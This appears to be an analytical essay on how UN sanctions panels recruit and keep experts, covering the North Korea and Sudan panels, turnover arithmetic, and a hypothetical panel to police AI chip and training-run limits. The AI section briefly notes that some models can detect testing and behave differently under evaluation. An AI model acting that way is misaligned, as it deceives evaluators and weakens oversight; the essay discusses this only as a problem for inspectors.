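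Some of the eight experts called the projectiles in two of the May launches "tactical guided weapons" rather than short-range ballistic missiles, and recorded their dissent in a footnote. By Kleine-Ahlbrandt's count, this was the panel's eighth report since 2012 to include a dissenting footnote. The panel had only one missile post, so most of the experts who had to take a position probably had no training in aerospace engineering.

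The finance expert traced accounts and the people behind them. North Korean agents used front companies, often registered in Hong Kong. Banks there told Kleine-Ahlbrandt that an owner could sell a company the day before making an illegal transfer. By the time the police arrived, the company no longer existed. Agents also wrote "Korean" as their nationality on company forms, and many clerks recorded them as South Korean.

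In 2019 the UN Panel of Experts reported that North Korean banks had more than 30 representatives abroad who controlled accounts and arranged payments, including for banned coal and oil. Kleine-Ahlbrandt told Wit that in one network, each agent with a single Chinese bank account operated like an entire bank.

Financial findings can depend on distinctions that a generalist might miss. After banks in the European Union closed accounts held by North Korea's main intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the agency moved the money to Asia. Closing an account, unlike freezing it, lets the owner take the money elsewhere. The panel therefore recommended that governments remind their banks that UN sanctions require a freeze.

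The maritime expert worked mainly with satellite images and the signals that ships broadcast to report their identity and position. Suppose a tanker stops transmitting in the East China Sea and reappears two days later. The expert finds a satellite image from those two days that shows the tanker beside another ship, with a hose between them. The expert must then identify the second ship and find out who owned, chartered and insured it. UN DPPA's *Maritime issues expert* covered all of these steps, from reading the signals to researching the insurance market.

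The *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2019) described a "massive increase" in illegal ship-to-ship transfers of oil products and coal. Some owners had tricked the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, into giving their vessels new identity numbers.

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea had difficulty establishing how much refined oil the country had imported. The Security Council had capped imports at 500,000 barrels a year, and one government told the panel that North Korea had already exceeded the cap in 2018. Another government questioned this. For the panel's 2020 report, the United States supplied images, data and calculations on oil deliveries. A photograph of a tanker in port does not show how full it was, so the panel needed someone who could check the assumptions behind the calculations.

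The work described in UN DPPA's *Customs and export controls expert* included looking for trade in goods just below the limits on control lists. If a government requires a licence for pumps above a certain capacity, for example, a buyer can order slightly smaller ones without breaking any rule. An expert who spots this can tell governments which limits are too loose.

According to UN DPPA's *Non-proliferation, procurement and trade expert*, the panel's trade expert had to find the international customs code for each banned commodity and regularly check trade data for North Korean exports under that code. Through its work on trade, the panel found that North Korea had acquired Rolls-Royce, Mercedes-Benz and Lexus cars, and that the world's largest container shipping line had unwittingly carried banned goods, which governments later seized.

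When DPPA recruited for the Iran panel in February 2026, it divided customs and export control between two people. UN DPPA's *Export control expert* covered control lists, and its *Customs expert* covered clearance procedures. The two subjects require different experience, since an official who licenses machine tool exports may never have inspected a shipping container.

### What the job notices required

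UN DPPA's *Missile issues and other technologies expert*, the 2024 notice for the North Korea panel, asked for knowledge of missile technology, including physics, aerospace engineering or "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". But candidates also needed:

- the usual ten years' relevant experience, including three in the field
- strong experience of field research or investigation
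- experience of writing high-quality reports
- experience of working in a complex political environment

The expert also had to investigate university exchanges and courses abroad where North Koreans might learn about weapons technology. The contract was for 12 months.

The degree requirement was much looser than the technical description, since a master's degree in political science or international relations was as acceptable as one in a technical field. A political scientist who had learned about missiles could therefore apply on the same terms as a rocket engineer with investigative skills. The other conditions favoured the political scientist, because an engineer who had spent ten years in a design office might know far more about guidance systems but have no field experience.

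DPPA used almost the same technical wording in its 2026 notice for the Iran panel, *Missile issues and other technologies expert*, but made investigative experience "highly desirable" instead of compulsory. This would have made it easier to hire someone from a laboratory or a manufacturer. But the notice also raised experience of the UN's rules and working methods from "desirable" to "highly desirable", which favoured insiders. It offered only about seven months' work, and few senior engineers would leave a permanent job for that.

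The change does not look like an attempt to attract technical specialists. UN DPPA's *Nuclear issues and other technologies expert* and *Maritime transport expert* (2026) still required investigative experience. Its *Finance expert* did not, although following money through front companies is investigative work.

### Posts on panels that monitor armed conflicts

Panels on civil wars divide their work differently. In a 2025 letter, the United Nations sought experts for its group on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in arms, armed groups, natural resources and finance (a single post), and humanitarian affairs. The United Nations (2024) had sought the same four kinds of expert for the Central African Republic, plus one on regional affairs.

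The experts also investigate different questions. In Congo, an arms expert may need to establish where a rifle came from, while an armed groups expert may need to find out who ordered an attack. A natural resources expert may trace gold from a mine to the trader who paid a militia for it. Much of the evidence comes from witnesses, so language skills matter more than laboratory skills. Both letters required fluent French, and the one on Congo listed Swahili and Lingala as advantages.

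Two panels can also give similar titles to very different jobs. In late 2025, the UN DPPA advertised for a *Maritime and Natural Resources Expert* on the Somalia panel to investigate breaches of the ban on charcoal exports and other trade that paid for weapons. The notice required significant fieldwork in countries emerging from conflict but did not mention ship-tracking signals or satellite images, which were central to the maritime post on the North Korea panel.

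The Somalia notice accepted degrees in military science, political science, international relations, law, journalism or "other relevant area". UN DPPA's *Arms Expert*, which closed in June 2026, added finance to the same list. Neither notice named engineering or any natural science. An engineer could apply under "other relevant area" but might reasonably think the UN wanted someone with a different background.

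DPPA does not seem to have tailored its lists of suitable degrees closely to each post. For the Libya panel, UN DPPA's *Armed Groups* began its list with finance, economics, business and accountancy. UN DPPA's *Finance Expert*, a job notice that closed on the same day, gave exactly the same list. These are odd subjects to put first for an expert on militias, so DPPA probably copied the wording from one notice to the other.

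Most posts on these panels do not require engineering expertise. The arms expert may need it when an armed group starts using drones or guided missiles, because the panel may then have to work out from wreckage who made a component and whether the manufacturer knew where it was going.

### How the North Korea panel learned about cyber theft

Until March 2016, the sanctions on North Korea dealt mainly with nuclear and missile technology and conventional arms. Over the next two years, the Council added bans or limits on coal, metals, seafood, textiles, oil and foreign work permits, among other things. Meanwhile, North Korea turned to stealing money online, which gave it income that did not depend on trade.

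Kleine-Ahlbrandt wrote the first section on these thefts to appear in a panel report. In 2019 she said she had begun to focus on the subject after the February 2016 attack on Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. In 2024 she told Wit that her investigation had begun in 2014. Her 2019 account is probably more accurate, because she joined the panel only in 2015.

North Korea's cyber thefts were a natural subject for the finance expert because they undermined the financial sanctions. North Korea's agents needed front companies, false papers and foreign helpers to move money through the banking system, and a bank could still freeze their accounts, whereas hackers could take the money from a bank directly.

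In one case from the panel's September 2019 report, hackers broke into the system that ran a whole country's cash machines. They forced 10,000 payouts in more than 20 countries within five hours, which suggests that they had many people collecting the cash. The panel recommended that governments regulate cryptocurrency exchanges like banks. It later investigated 17 cryptocurrency thefts from 2023, worth a total of about $750 million, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

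Seven of the North Korea panel's eight subjects were essentially the same in 2024 as in 2017. The eighth changed from air transport to non-proliferation and regional security. The UN did not create a cyber post, although hacking became one of North Korea's main sources of money in those years.

DPPA did not rewrite the finance post either. Its 2024 notice, *Finance and economics expert*, listed gold, bulk cash and front companies among the ways North Korea evaded financial sanctions. It did not mention hacking or cryptocurrency, so DPPA could have hired a finance expert who knew nothing about either. The 2026 finance notice for the Iran panel also omitted them.

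The panel therefore seems to have covered cyber theft by having an existing expert learn about it. Governments may also have supplied leads, as they did for other investigations. None of the eight notices includes computer security among the skills sought or mentions a technical adviser whom the experts could consult.

Jenny Jun, an outside researcher, said a later panel report did not "add anything to the existing narrative" on North Korean hacking, according to NK News' *UN report calls for sanctioning North Korean spy chief to counter cybercrime*. She found that it mostly lacked specifics and that its recommendations repeated existing countermeasures.

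A report that repeats known facts can still be useful. Penton-Voak, the former coordinator, wrote on 38 North that the panel's reports probably contained little that was new to governments with a strategic interest in Korea. Most other UN members had no comparable source. But Jun's criticism matters if the panel is supposed to establish facts for itself. Proving who carried out a hack is difficult, as Kleine-Ahlbrandt acknowledged, and an expert in banking would usually have to rely on the conclusions of governments and security companies.

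One finance expert was responsible for banks and front companies, shared the monitoring of the coal and mineral bans and, in practice, also covered hacking. Several former members told NK News that a single vacancy threatened to seriously weaken the panel's work on North Korea's financial networks.

After the panel ended, a group of governments set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) covers only hacking and North Koreans who do IT work for foreign clients. The chapter on these workers runs to almost 40 pages. A UN panel that had to report on 26 measures twice a year could not easily have given one subject so much space.

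### Specialists and investigators

Penton-Voak called for trained investigators, meaning people with the skills for open-source and more sensitive inquiries. He did not mention scientists or engineers. The arms experts LeBrun and Rigual interviewed also ranked investigative skills among the most important.

UN panels already recruit mostly along these lines. Griffiths said experts on the other panels came from police work, customs, humanitarian aid, diplomacy, the armed forces, defence and intelligence, and also included field researchers, academics, journalists and former UN staff. He mentioned no engineers or scientists, though some of the academics may have been.

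The argument for investigators is that their skills carry over from one subject to another. Kleine-Ahlbrandt could move from front companies to hackers because in both cases she had to find out where the money went and prove it to sceptical colleagues. Specialist knowledge of one kind of centrifuge is much less useful when the Council extends sanctions to an unrelated subject such as seafood.

Investigators can fail to recognise a violation. Suppose a panel made up entirely of investigators obtains an invoice for a batch of gyroscopes. They trace the shipment through two front companies to the buyer, but drop the case because the gyroscopes fall just below the limit on the control list. A missile engineer would have noticed that the gyroscopes were accurate enough to steer a short-range missile.

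A panel of eight engineers like Kos would have the opposite problem. They could agree on what the gyroscopes were for but not know how to find the buyer. They might write to the front company too early and give it time to destroy its records. Or they might publish an accusation, based on a single source, that the accused government would find easy to rebut.

An investigator's failure to understand a tip is harder to correct than a poorly sourced accusation. Kleine-Ahlbrandt said that the expert responsible for a subject decides whether a tip justifies an investigation, so an expert who does not understand the tip can end the case before anyone else considers it. The other experts can challenge a poorly sourced accusation when they debate the draft.

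The recruitment notices asked every candidate for both technical and investigative skills. That is reasonable when a panel has one expert per subject, but few people have both, and those who do can often earn more elsewhere. The panel could instead have had specialists and investigators work on cases together, but it would have needed enough people for specialists to help with other experts' cases as well as their own.

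Kleine-Ahlbrandt said in 2019 that the panel's experts never led investigations related to their own countries, although they could assist. This practice also made it risky to have only one specialist in a subject. If a French company had supplied missile parts, for example, the French missile expert would have had to let a colleague lead. The procurement expert might have been able to take over, because that post also required knowledge of missile and nuclear technology. According to the notices, no second post required expertise in banking or shipping.

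### Obsolete computers and little research help

Penton-Voak wrote that the panel's computer systems were obsolete and prevented "even the most basic analytical investigation". He argued that a replacement body would need proper computing, satellite images, databases and analytical tools, "none of which come cheap". Kleine-Ahlbrandt had complained in 2019 that the experts got "minimal research support" from the Secretariat, which had other priorities, just as North Korea's methods were becoming more complicated.

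Griffiths was more positive in his testimony that year, thanking Secretariat staff without whom the investigations and reports "would not have been possible". He was still the coordinator, though, and may have been less free to criticise than the two former members. The accounts are compatible, since the staff could have been both indispensable and too few. None of the three gave figures for staff or equipment, so it is hard to judge the size of the panel's shortfall.

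Poor equipment also makes a panel less independent. If the experts cannot buy or analyse enough satellite images, they have to rely more on governments that can, as with the American calculations of oil deliveries. Better tools would have reduced the reliance on Western information that Russia complained about, even with the same mix of nationalities on the panel.

New experts also need to learn how a panel works. Contributors to *Supporting sanctions infrastructure* wanted the Secretariat to give all of them a standard introduction that took account of their different professions. It would explain the available investigative resources, the procedures and what it means to be "independent". A former UN official may already know most of this, but an engineer straight from industry would not, and would have very little time to learn it on a seven-month contract.

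## What is lost when experts leave

An expert who has just learned how a panel works may be gone within a year. Each contract lasts about as long as the panel's mandate, experts must compete for their own posts when the Council renews the panel, and the UN makes even the best experts leave after five years.

### Why the posts are temporary

Under the rules of the UN Office of Human Resources, a panel contract carries no expectation of renewal, "legal or otherwise", however long the expert has served. A renewed contract may come on different terms. To keep an expert beyond the usual 24 months, DPPA must submit a request justifying the extension.

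The tenure cap forces long-serving experts to take a break but lets them return, because it allows at most 60 months of service in any 66. Suppose Marta Kos, the invented missile engineer, joins a panel on 1 January 2027 and serves without a break. She must leave at the end of 2031 and cannot take any UN engagement, including on another panel, until July 2032. She could then serve another five years.

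Short contracts let DPPA replace a weak expert without dismissing anyone. They also keep consultants from becoming permanent staff by default. The guidelines base the cap on the general rule for consultants and do not give a reason for it, but one of four specialists whom the Canadian foreign ministry consulted in 2006 offered one. According to the Human Security Research and Outreach Program's *UN sanctions expert panels and monitoring mechanisms* (2006), the specialist said that repeated extensions had made panels less effective because members became "addicted to being involved for financial and prestige reasons".

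Annual renewal gives experts a reason to please the people who decide whether to renew them. The cap on years of service removes that reason in the last year it allows, because the expert can't be renewed again.

### How long experts stay

Successive appointment letters also show how long experts stay. The panel on Sudan, which monitors sanctions over the conflict in Darfur, started with four experts in 2005, and the Security Council added a fifth in 2006 (UN Security Council, 2016).

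Ban (2012) named five experts in *Letter dated 20 April 2012 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*. Only one of them, Issa Maraut of France, was still on the panel eleven months later, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 March 2013 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2013).

The 2018 team stayed together much longer. Its five members wrote the panel's report for that year (Wanjala, Ciesay and colleagues, 2019, *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Sudan*). In 2019 the committee's chair told the UN Security Council that the five people proposed for the next term were "all incumbent". Guterres (2020) appointed the same five again in *Letter dated 10 March 2020 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*.

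Turnover later rose. *Letter dated 4 April 2023 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2023) listed five experts, two of whom were missing from *Letter dated 22 April 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024). The 2024 letter listed four people, two of whom were missing from *Letter dated 2 October 2025 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2025).

| Sudan panels compared | Experts on earlier panel | Named again | Not named again |
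|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2013 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2018 and 2019 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2019 and 2020 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **24** | **16 (67%)** | **8 (33%)** |

If a third of the experts leave at each renewal, the average stay is about three terms, or roughly three years. This is a loose estimate from five renewals, in which departures ranged from none to four out of five experts. The Secretary-General had not yet filled one post in April 2024 and two in October 2025, so an expert counted as having left may have returned later.

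Two comparisons over longer periods suggest slightly longer stays. Three of the five members of the 2020 Sudan panel had left by 2023. Four of the seven experts newly appointed to the North Korea panel in a United Nations letter of April 2014 had left by April 2017. Both cases imply that about a quarter of the experts left each year and that the average stay was around four years. Hugh Griffiths, one of the seven, was still the coordinator in 2019, so a few people serve for about as long as the cap allows.

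Some experts leave and return. Thomas Bifwoli Wanjala of Kenya was on the Sudan panel in 2018 and 2023, was not named in the April 2024 letter, and was on the panel again in October 2025. Wanjala and Vincent Darracq of France were both on the panel at the start and end of the six years from 2018 to 2024. If the UN applied its cap on length of service, neither can have served for all six years.

Others move between panels. Andrei Kolmakov of Russia was the finance expert on the South Sudan panel in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 August 2018 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2018). By 2023 he was the regional expert on the Sudan panel. Lipika Majumdar Roy Choudhury coordinated the Sudan panel in 2012 and the Yemen panel in 2025. The count for one panel therefore understates how much experience the UN as a whole keeps. The UN keeps general skills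 better than local knowledge, since an expert's contacts in Darfur are of little use in Yemen.

### How long posts stay empty

The longest gap between Sudan panels in the United Nations list of appointments for 2005 to 2024 came in 2016. The old panel's mandate ended on 12 March, and the letter appointing the next one is dated 7 October, 209 days later. Russia had held up the appointment, according to Security Council Report's *Sudan (Darfur)* (2016). The committee's chair told the Council on 27 September that the new panel had been appointed, so the real gap may have been a little shorter. The new experts had about five months before their mandate ended.

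The gap in 2025 was nearly as long, at 204 days, and two of the five posts were still vacant when it ended. Those two posts were empty for longer than any in 2016 unless the Secretary-General filled them within five days. The panel did not present its work plan until 3 December (United Nations, 2025, *Security Council Committee Concerning Sudan Considers Work Plan Presented by Its Panel*). In 2022, it presented its plan less than four weeks after its appointment (United Nations, 2022, *Security Council Committee concerning Sudan Considers Work Plan Presented by Its Panel*).

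The Council originally wanted the panel's final report by 13 January 2026, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council renews Sudan sanctions panel for one year* (2025). That was less than six weeks after the panel presented its plan, but by then the Council had extended the mandate to October 2026 (United Nations, 2025, *Security Council Renews Sudan Sanctions Regime, Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2791 (2025)*).

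An even longer gap followed Russia's 2021 hold on the panel for the Central African Republic. The previous experts' terms ended around the end of August, and the Secretary-General named new experts about seven and a half months later, on 18 April 2022 (United Nations, 2022, *Letter dated 18 April 2022 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*). They had 135 days left to work. Another expert, named on 1 June, had 91 days (United Nations, 2022, *Letter dated 1 June 2022 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President*).

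Shorter gaps are common. Between 2006 and 2014, most new Sudan panels started one to three months after the old mandate ended. The first panel's four members waited almost seven weeks for approval while the committee and the Secretariat discussed how to choose them (UN Security Council, 2006). From 2017 to 2022, at least four of the five experts were appointed within a week of the old mandate's end. The same five people served for at least three of those years, which probably helped, because DPPA did not have to find anyone new and the committee had already cleared every name. The Council may also have been arguing less over Sudan.

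### What a departure costs in working time

How much work a panel loses to turnover depends mostly on how long its experts stay. For example, a full panel of eight experts provides 96 person-months of work a year. If an expert leaves, the panel might lose seven person-months, three while the post is vacant and four while the new expert learns the job. These numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

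| Average stay | Departures a year | Person-months lost a year | Share of the panel's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 28 | 29% |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 18.7 | 19% |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 11.2 | 12% |

The share lost is the seven months divided by the average stay in months, so it would be the same for a panel of five. If experts stay three years, as the Sudan letters suggest, the panel would lose about a fifth of its work to turnover.

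The example probably overstates the loss, since a new expert does some useful work while learning. If only half of the four learning months is counted as lost, the total loss per departure is five months, and the share lost falls to 21% for two-year stays and 8% for five-year stays.

In another way, the example understates the loss. When the only missile expert leaves a panel of eight, the panel may do no missile work until a successor arrives.

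A panel loses much more working time to a gap between mandates than to an ordinary departure, because all its experts stop work, including those who will be reappointed. In 2016 the Sudan panel lost almost seven months of work from each of its five members, or about 34 of the year's 60 person-months. Under the assumptions above, and if experts stay for two years, a five-member panel would take two years to lose that much time to ordinary turnover.

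### What the files keep

Before a contract ends, an expert must hand over all the documents collected for the panel and enter the required data in the UN's information system. The expert must also write an end-of-assignment report. The coordinator oversees the archive and writes a separate report on how the panel organised its work. The Secretariat may help, but the UN Office of Human Resources makes each expert "solely responsible" for the handover.

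Record-keeping used to be much worse. Participants in the 2006 consultation heard that a team monitoring sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban had left its successors few or no files. A Secretariat official described unopened boxes in a conference room, and a former panel member still had files in a family apartment.

By 2015 the panels had a shared database, but experts had to be in New York to add anything to it, according to LeBrun and Rigual. A newer system allowed remote access but only stored documents, so experts could not use it to look for patterns in arms flows. This was a weakness because one participant in 2006 had noticed that the same companies and countries of origin appeared in report after report. If an arms broker appears in the files of two panels, a new expert can find the connection only by knowing where to look.

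Even a perfect archive would not preserve an expert's relationships with contacts. Suppose a customs officer at a port calls Kos whenever a suspicious crate comes through. Kos can leave the officer's number for her successor, unless she has promised to keep it secret, but the officer may not want to risk a job by talking to a stranger. Losing such a source can end an investigation. Experts told LeBrun and Rigual that someone who joined mid-mandate could struggle to take over a predecessor's relationships, particularly if the predecessor had been asked to resign.

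Technical judgement is also hard to pass on. Kos's files may contain an invoice for gyroscopes with a note that she had decided not to pursue it. She may have known that the model was too inaccurate for a missile, or she may have run out of time. If the note does not give the reason, her successor has to repeat her work or trust her decision without understanding it.

Almost all the experts LeBrun and Rigual interviewed thought that meeting outgoing members would make newcomers significantly more effective. The 2023 guidelines do not require such meetings, and they are unlikely because the outgoing member's contract has often ended before the UN knows who the successor will be. Overlapping their contracts would mean paying two people for one post, but in the worked example, a two-week overlap would be worthwhile if it shortened the newcomer's four months of learning by more than two weeks.

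Some experts told the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions that the UN staff assigned to them were shared with others and could be moved to different jobs under the UN's mobility policy. Staff who could preserve a departing expert's knowledge might therefore leave at about the same time as the expert.

Three experts resigned from the Sudan panel in August and September 2011 amid complaints of bad management, incompetence and a lack of neutrality, according to LeBrun and Rigual. The panel's former arms, aviation and regional experts, probably the same three people, then sent the committee their own findings from several months' work (Gramizzi, Lewis and Tubiana, 2011, *Letter dated 24 January 2011 from former Members of the Panel*). The letter's date is almost certainly a slip for January 2012, because the Secretary-General had appointed the first members of that panel only on 19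 January 2011.

The three experts' document was in a case file at the International Criminal Court by July 2012, so their findings were not lost when they left the panel. But they had left as private individuals, and the panel had not endorsed the findings. In October 2011 the Secretary-General had appointed five experts for the next term, who then had about four months.

### Proposals for a permanent body

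The 2006 consultation was held to decide whether a permanent or semi-permanent monitoring body would solve these problems. Its four participants, a Canadian diplomat and three specialists from research and policy organisations, generally did not want one.

One participant proposed a group whose members would each have had one non-renewable contract of 18 or 24 months. The group would have worked on questions common to all sanctions regimes, kept databases up to date, followed up old reports and looked at neglected cases such as Sierra Leone and Rwanda. Its members would not have had to worry about renewal, but they would have left quickly. If each change of member loses seven months of work, as assumed above, stays of 18 months would have lost 39% of the group's work.

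The Human Security Research and Outreach Program recorded three main objections to a standing body:

- The UN's "culture of consensus" would corrupt it sooner than it would a temporary panel.
- The Secretariat's sanctions staff already did much of what such a body would do, from research to passing information between panels.
- Panels fell short mainly because governments and companies refused to cooperate, which no reorganisation in New York would change.

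The first objection is plausible because permanent staff depend on the UN for their careers. One former expert told LeBrun and Rigual that the Secretariat wanted to "avoid waves", whereas panels existed to "dig up the dirt". But outside experts can also come under pressure, as the consensus rule on the North Korea panel showed. The second objection is weaker if the UN keeps moving permanent staff to other jobs. The third is largely right, though a new investigator can at least learn whom not to rely on from a good record of who refused to answer and when.

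Another participant suggested hiring a monitoring company. It would keep its knowledge from one contract to the next, and the risk of losing the contract to a competitor would keep it efficient. Others worried about conflicts of interest and about lawsuits from the people it accused. All four supported a better information system. One thought building it would take about two years and a lot of money, while others expected it to be fairly easy and cheap.

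Later proposals were more modest. In 2015, the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions called for a "sustainable system" of appointments, which could equally mean longer contracts or permanent staff. When LeBrun and Rigual asked their 17 experts how to improve panels, four wanted mandates longer than 12 months, even if only by three months.

### When turnover helps

A new expert may question a theory that the rest of the panel has stopped questioning. If Kos has relied on the same intelligence officer for four years, she may no longer notice when the information suits that officer's government. Her successor has no friendship to protect and may ask for a second source.

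Turnover brings new perspectives only if the newcomers come from outside the same circle. One participant in 2006 complained that panel appointments could usually be traced to recommendations from people already serving, and that this was not always healthy. Another thought that members were coming from a wider range of backgrounds, and that the overlap in expertise between panels gave their work some continuity. Both could be right, because an expert who moves from one panel to another brings experience but probably also the habits of the first panel.

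Replacing a weak expert can also make up for the disruption. Suppose an expert does half as much useful work as a good replacement would, and the change again means seven lost months. During the change, the panel loses the equivalent of three and a half months of the replacement's work. It then gains half a month's work every month, so it makes up the loss 14 months after the departure. If the old expert was 80% as good as the replacement, this takes 35 months, about as long as the average stay on the Sudan panel.

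DPPA can in principle use the annual interview to keep adequate experts and replace weak ones, but the tenure cap removes everyone after five years of continuous service, including the people a panel would most like to keep.

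## Recruiting semiconductor and machine-learning experts

No UN sanctions panel monitors artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose the Council limited how many AI chips a state could buy, or how large a training run its companies could carry out, and asked a panel to look for breaches. AI chips are processors that do the large amount of arithmetic AI models require. A training run is the weeks or months of computing in which a developer produces a model from data. The UN would have to persuade experts to join this panel, and the tenure cap would eventually remove them too.

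### Eight draft posts

The draft below has as many posts as the North Korea panel had.

| Post | What the expert must be able to judge | Closest existing post |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Whether a chip is faster than the limit allows, and what a factory could make | Nuclear issues, for recognising dual-use equipment |
| Data-centre hardware and power | How many chips a building holds and how many are running | Nuclear issues, for reading aerial images of plants |
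| Training methods | How much computing a run used, and whether the developer split it up to stay under the limit | Missile issues, which accepts a background in computer simulation |
| Model evaluation | What a model can do, and whether it behaves differently under test | Missile issues, for judging a weapon from its tests |
| Cyber security | Whether computer logs are genuine, and how to protect the panel's own files | None; the finance expert covered hacking |
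| Finance | Who paid for chips or rented computing time | Finance and economics |
| Customs and export controls | How chips crossed a border, and under what licence | Customs and export controls |
| Law | Who controls a company or data centre, and what the panel may see and publish | None, although a law degree qualifies a candidate for many posts |

DPPA could probably fill the finance and customs posts with people it already knows. A finance expert who has traced front companies in Hong Kong could trace the buyers of smuggled chips in much the same way. The first five posts need specialists of a kind the UN has rarely, if ever, had to recruit.

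A generalist could not cover these subjects. Suppose, for example, that the Council has capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a data centre has spent 30 days training one model. To estimate the run's size, the panel multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time in seconds.

The hardware expert finds from electricity records that the site draws 150 megawatts. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, the site can power 100,000 chips. The chip expert identifies the chips as a type that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the number of operations performed in that time now depends on how efficiently the developer used its chips.

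| Share of top speed achieved | Operations in 30 days | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

These numbers are illustrative, but anyone accused of a breach would dispute the same points. The training expert would have to defend the 40% figure against a government that insists on 30%. If a fifth of the chips were idle, even 40% would put the run under the limit. The developer might also claim to have carried out two separate 15-day runs, with the second starting from the model the first produced.

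If the limit depended on what a model can do, the panel would need the evaluation expert most, and that expert would need early access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model just before release miss a good deal, because a company may use the model internally long before then, much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, and some models can detect testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face. The software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests the model alone may misjudge it.

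The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) would have to rewrite its usual job notice to recruit these experts. Its 2024 notice for a missile expert required only one software skill, "excellent knowledge of Microsoft Office applications". The generic terms of reference also require long fieldwork in countries emerging from conflict, which hardly any chip designer has. DPPA can adapt those terms to each post, so this is the easiest problem to fix.

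### What the UN could pay

The budget request for the Iran panel implies a fee well below $312,500 a year for each expert. An expert who moved to New York would also receive a living allowance of $79,200 a year.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised research engineering jobs at about $315,000 to $560,000 a year. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, advertised senior engineering jobs at roughly $180,000 to $360,000. Neither range includes shares, and pay has probably risen since then. The UN could perhaps match the lower end of Nvidia's range but could not come close to a senior researcher's pay at an AI company.

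Public bodies hire such people for less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025, with the top of that range worth around $190,000. The EU AI Office, which supervises the makers of the largest models in Europe, has hired technical specialists on European Commission contracts, which generally pay even less. A UN fee of $190,000 a year would be just under $16,000 a month. That might fit the Iran panel's budget, but the UN's fee bands might not allow it.

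But the British institute also gives its staff technical colleagues, computing power and a reasonable chance of keeping their jobs into the next year. A panel expert gets a contract of a year or less, buys their own insurance and may have no colleague who can check their work. Pay is therefore probably not the main obstacle for people who would accept a public salary.

The funding of outside organisations shows what it costs to compete for these experts. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about 28 times the Secretariat's 2026 budget request for the Iran panel, though METR may spend the money over several years and does much more than inspect companies.

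### Employers and shares

AI companies and chip firms pay many employees partly in shares. Suppose an engineer leaves a company still holding $3 million of its shares and joins the panel for a fee of $200,000 a year. If a finding against the company cuts its value by 7%, the engineer loses $210,000, more than the year's fee. Even if the engineer is honest, a government that dislikes some other finding can easily discredit the panel by pointing to the shares.

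According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), people who assess an AI company should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially. The UN's 2023 guidelines have no specific rule on shares and leave experts' conduct to a separate bulletin. The 2024 missile notice barred close relatives of UN staff but did not mention investments.

A ban on owning shares would be hard to apply. Employees of a private company often cannot sell their shares whenever they like, and those who can may not want to give up valuable shares for a one-year contract. The UN could ask experts to put their holdings in a trust they do not control, but they would still know roughly what was in it. It could also make them wait some months after leaving a company, but their technical knowledge would become dated in the meantime.

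Experts may have social ties to AI companies as well as shares in them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR's staff might often have to do the same.

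METR has tried to avoid financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic does not pay it for its assessments, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This answers the objection about money but leaves the one about friendships, which would be hard to answer in any field where most of the experts have worked together.

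The UN could recruit academics instead, though many consult for companies or rely on companies for computing power. It could also ask a government to lend it a specialist. This would remove the tie to a company, but the specialist would then depend on a ministry for the next posting, and former members of the North Korea panel thought such people were more open to pressure.

Experts could also stay out of cases that involve a former employer, just as North Korea panel members did not lead investigations into their own countries. But because there are only a handful of major chip firms, a panel with one chip expert could easily have to leave its most important case to someone who did not understand it.

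### Secrets that colleagues may not share

A panel's members debate the evidence and agree on a text, so each needs to see what the others have found. On an AI panel, American export rules could prevent this, because they treat explaining certain controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same New York office. An American chip expert might need a licence before telling a Chinese colleague why a factory's equipment could make a banned chip.

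Publicly available information is generally exempt, so the American could rely on published papers and product specifications. Cases in which the proof depended on manufacturing know-how would be more difficult. UN immunity might cover what the expert said on mission, but the Secretary-General can waive it, and an engineer who hoped to return to the chip industry would be unlikely to want to test it in court.

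If the panel worked by consensus, the Chinese expert would have to approve a finding without seeing the reasons for it. The expert could reasonably refuse, but nobody could tell whether the refusal was obstruction ordered by Beijing.

An outside laboratory could examine a seized chip and tell the panel only whether its speed exceeds the limit, so no expert would have to reveal how such chips are made. But every member would have to trust the laboratory, and the best-equipped laboratories are in the countries with the largest stake in the answer. Sending the chip to two laboratories in rival states would help, but it would double the cost and the laboratories might disagree.

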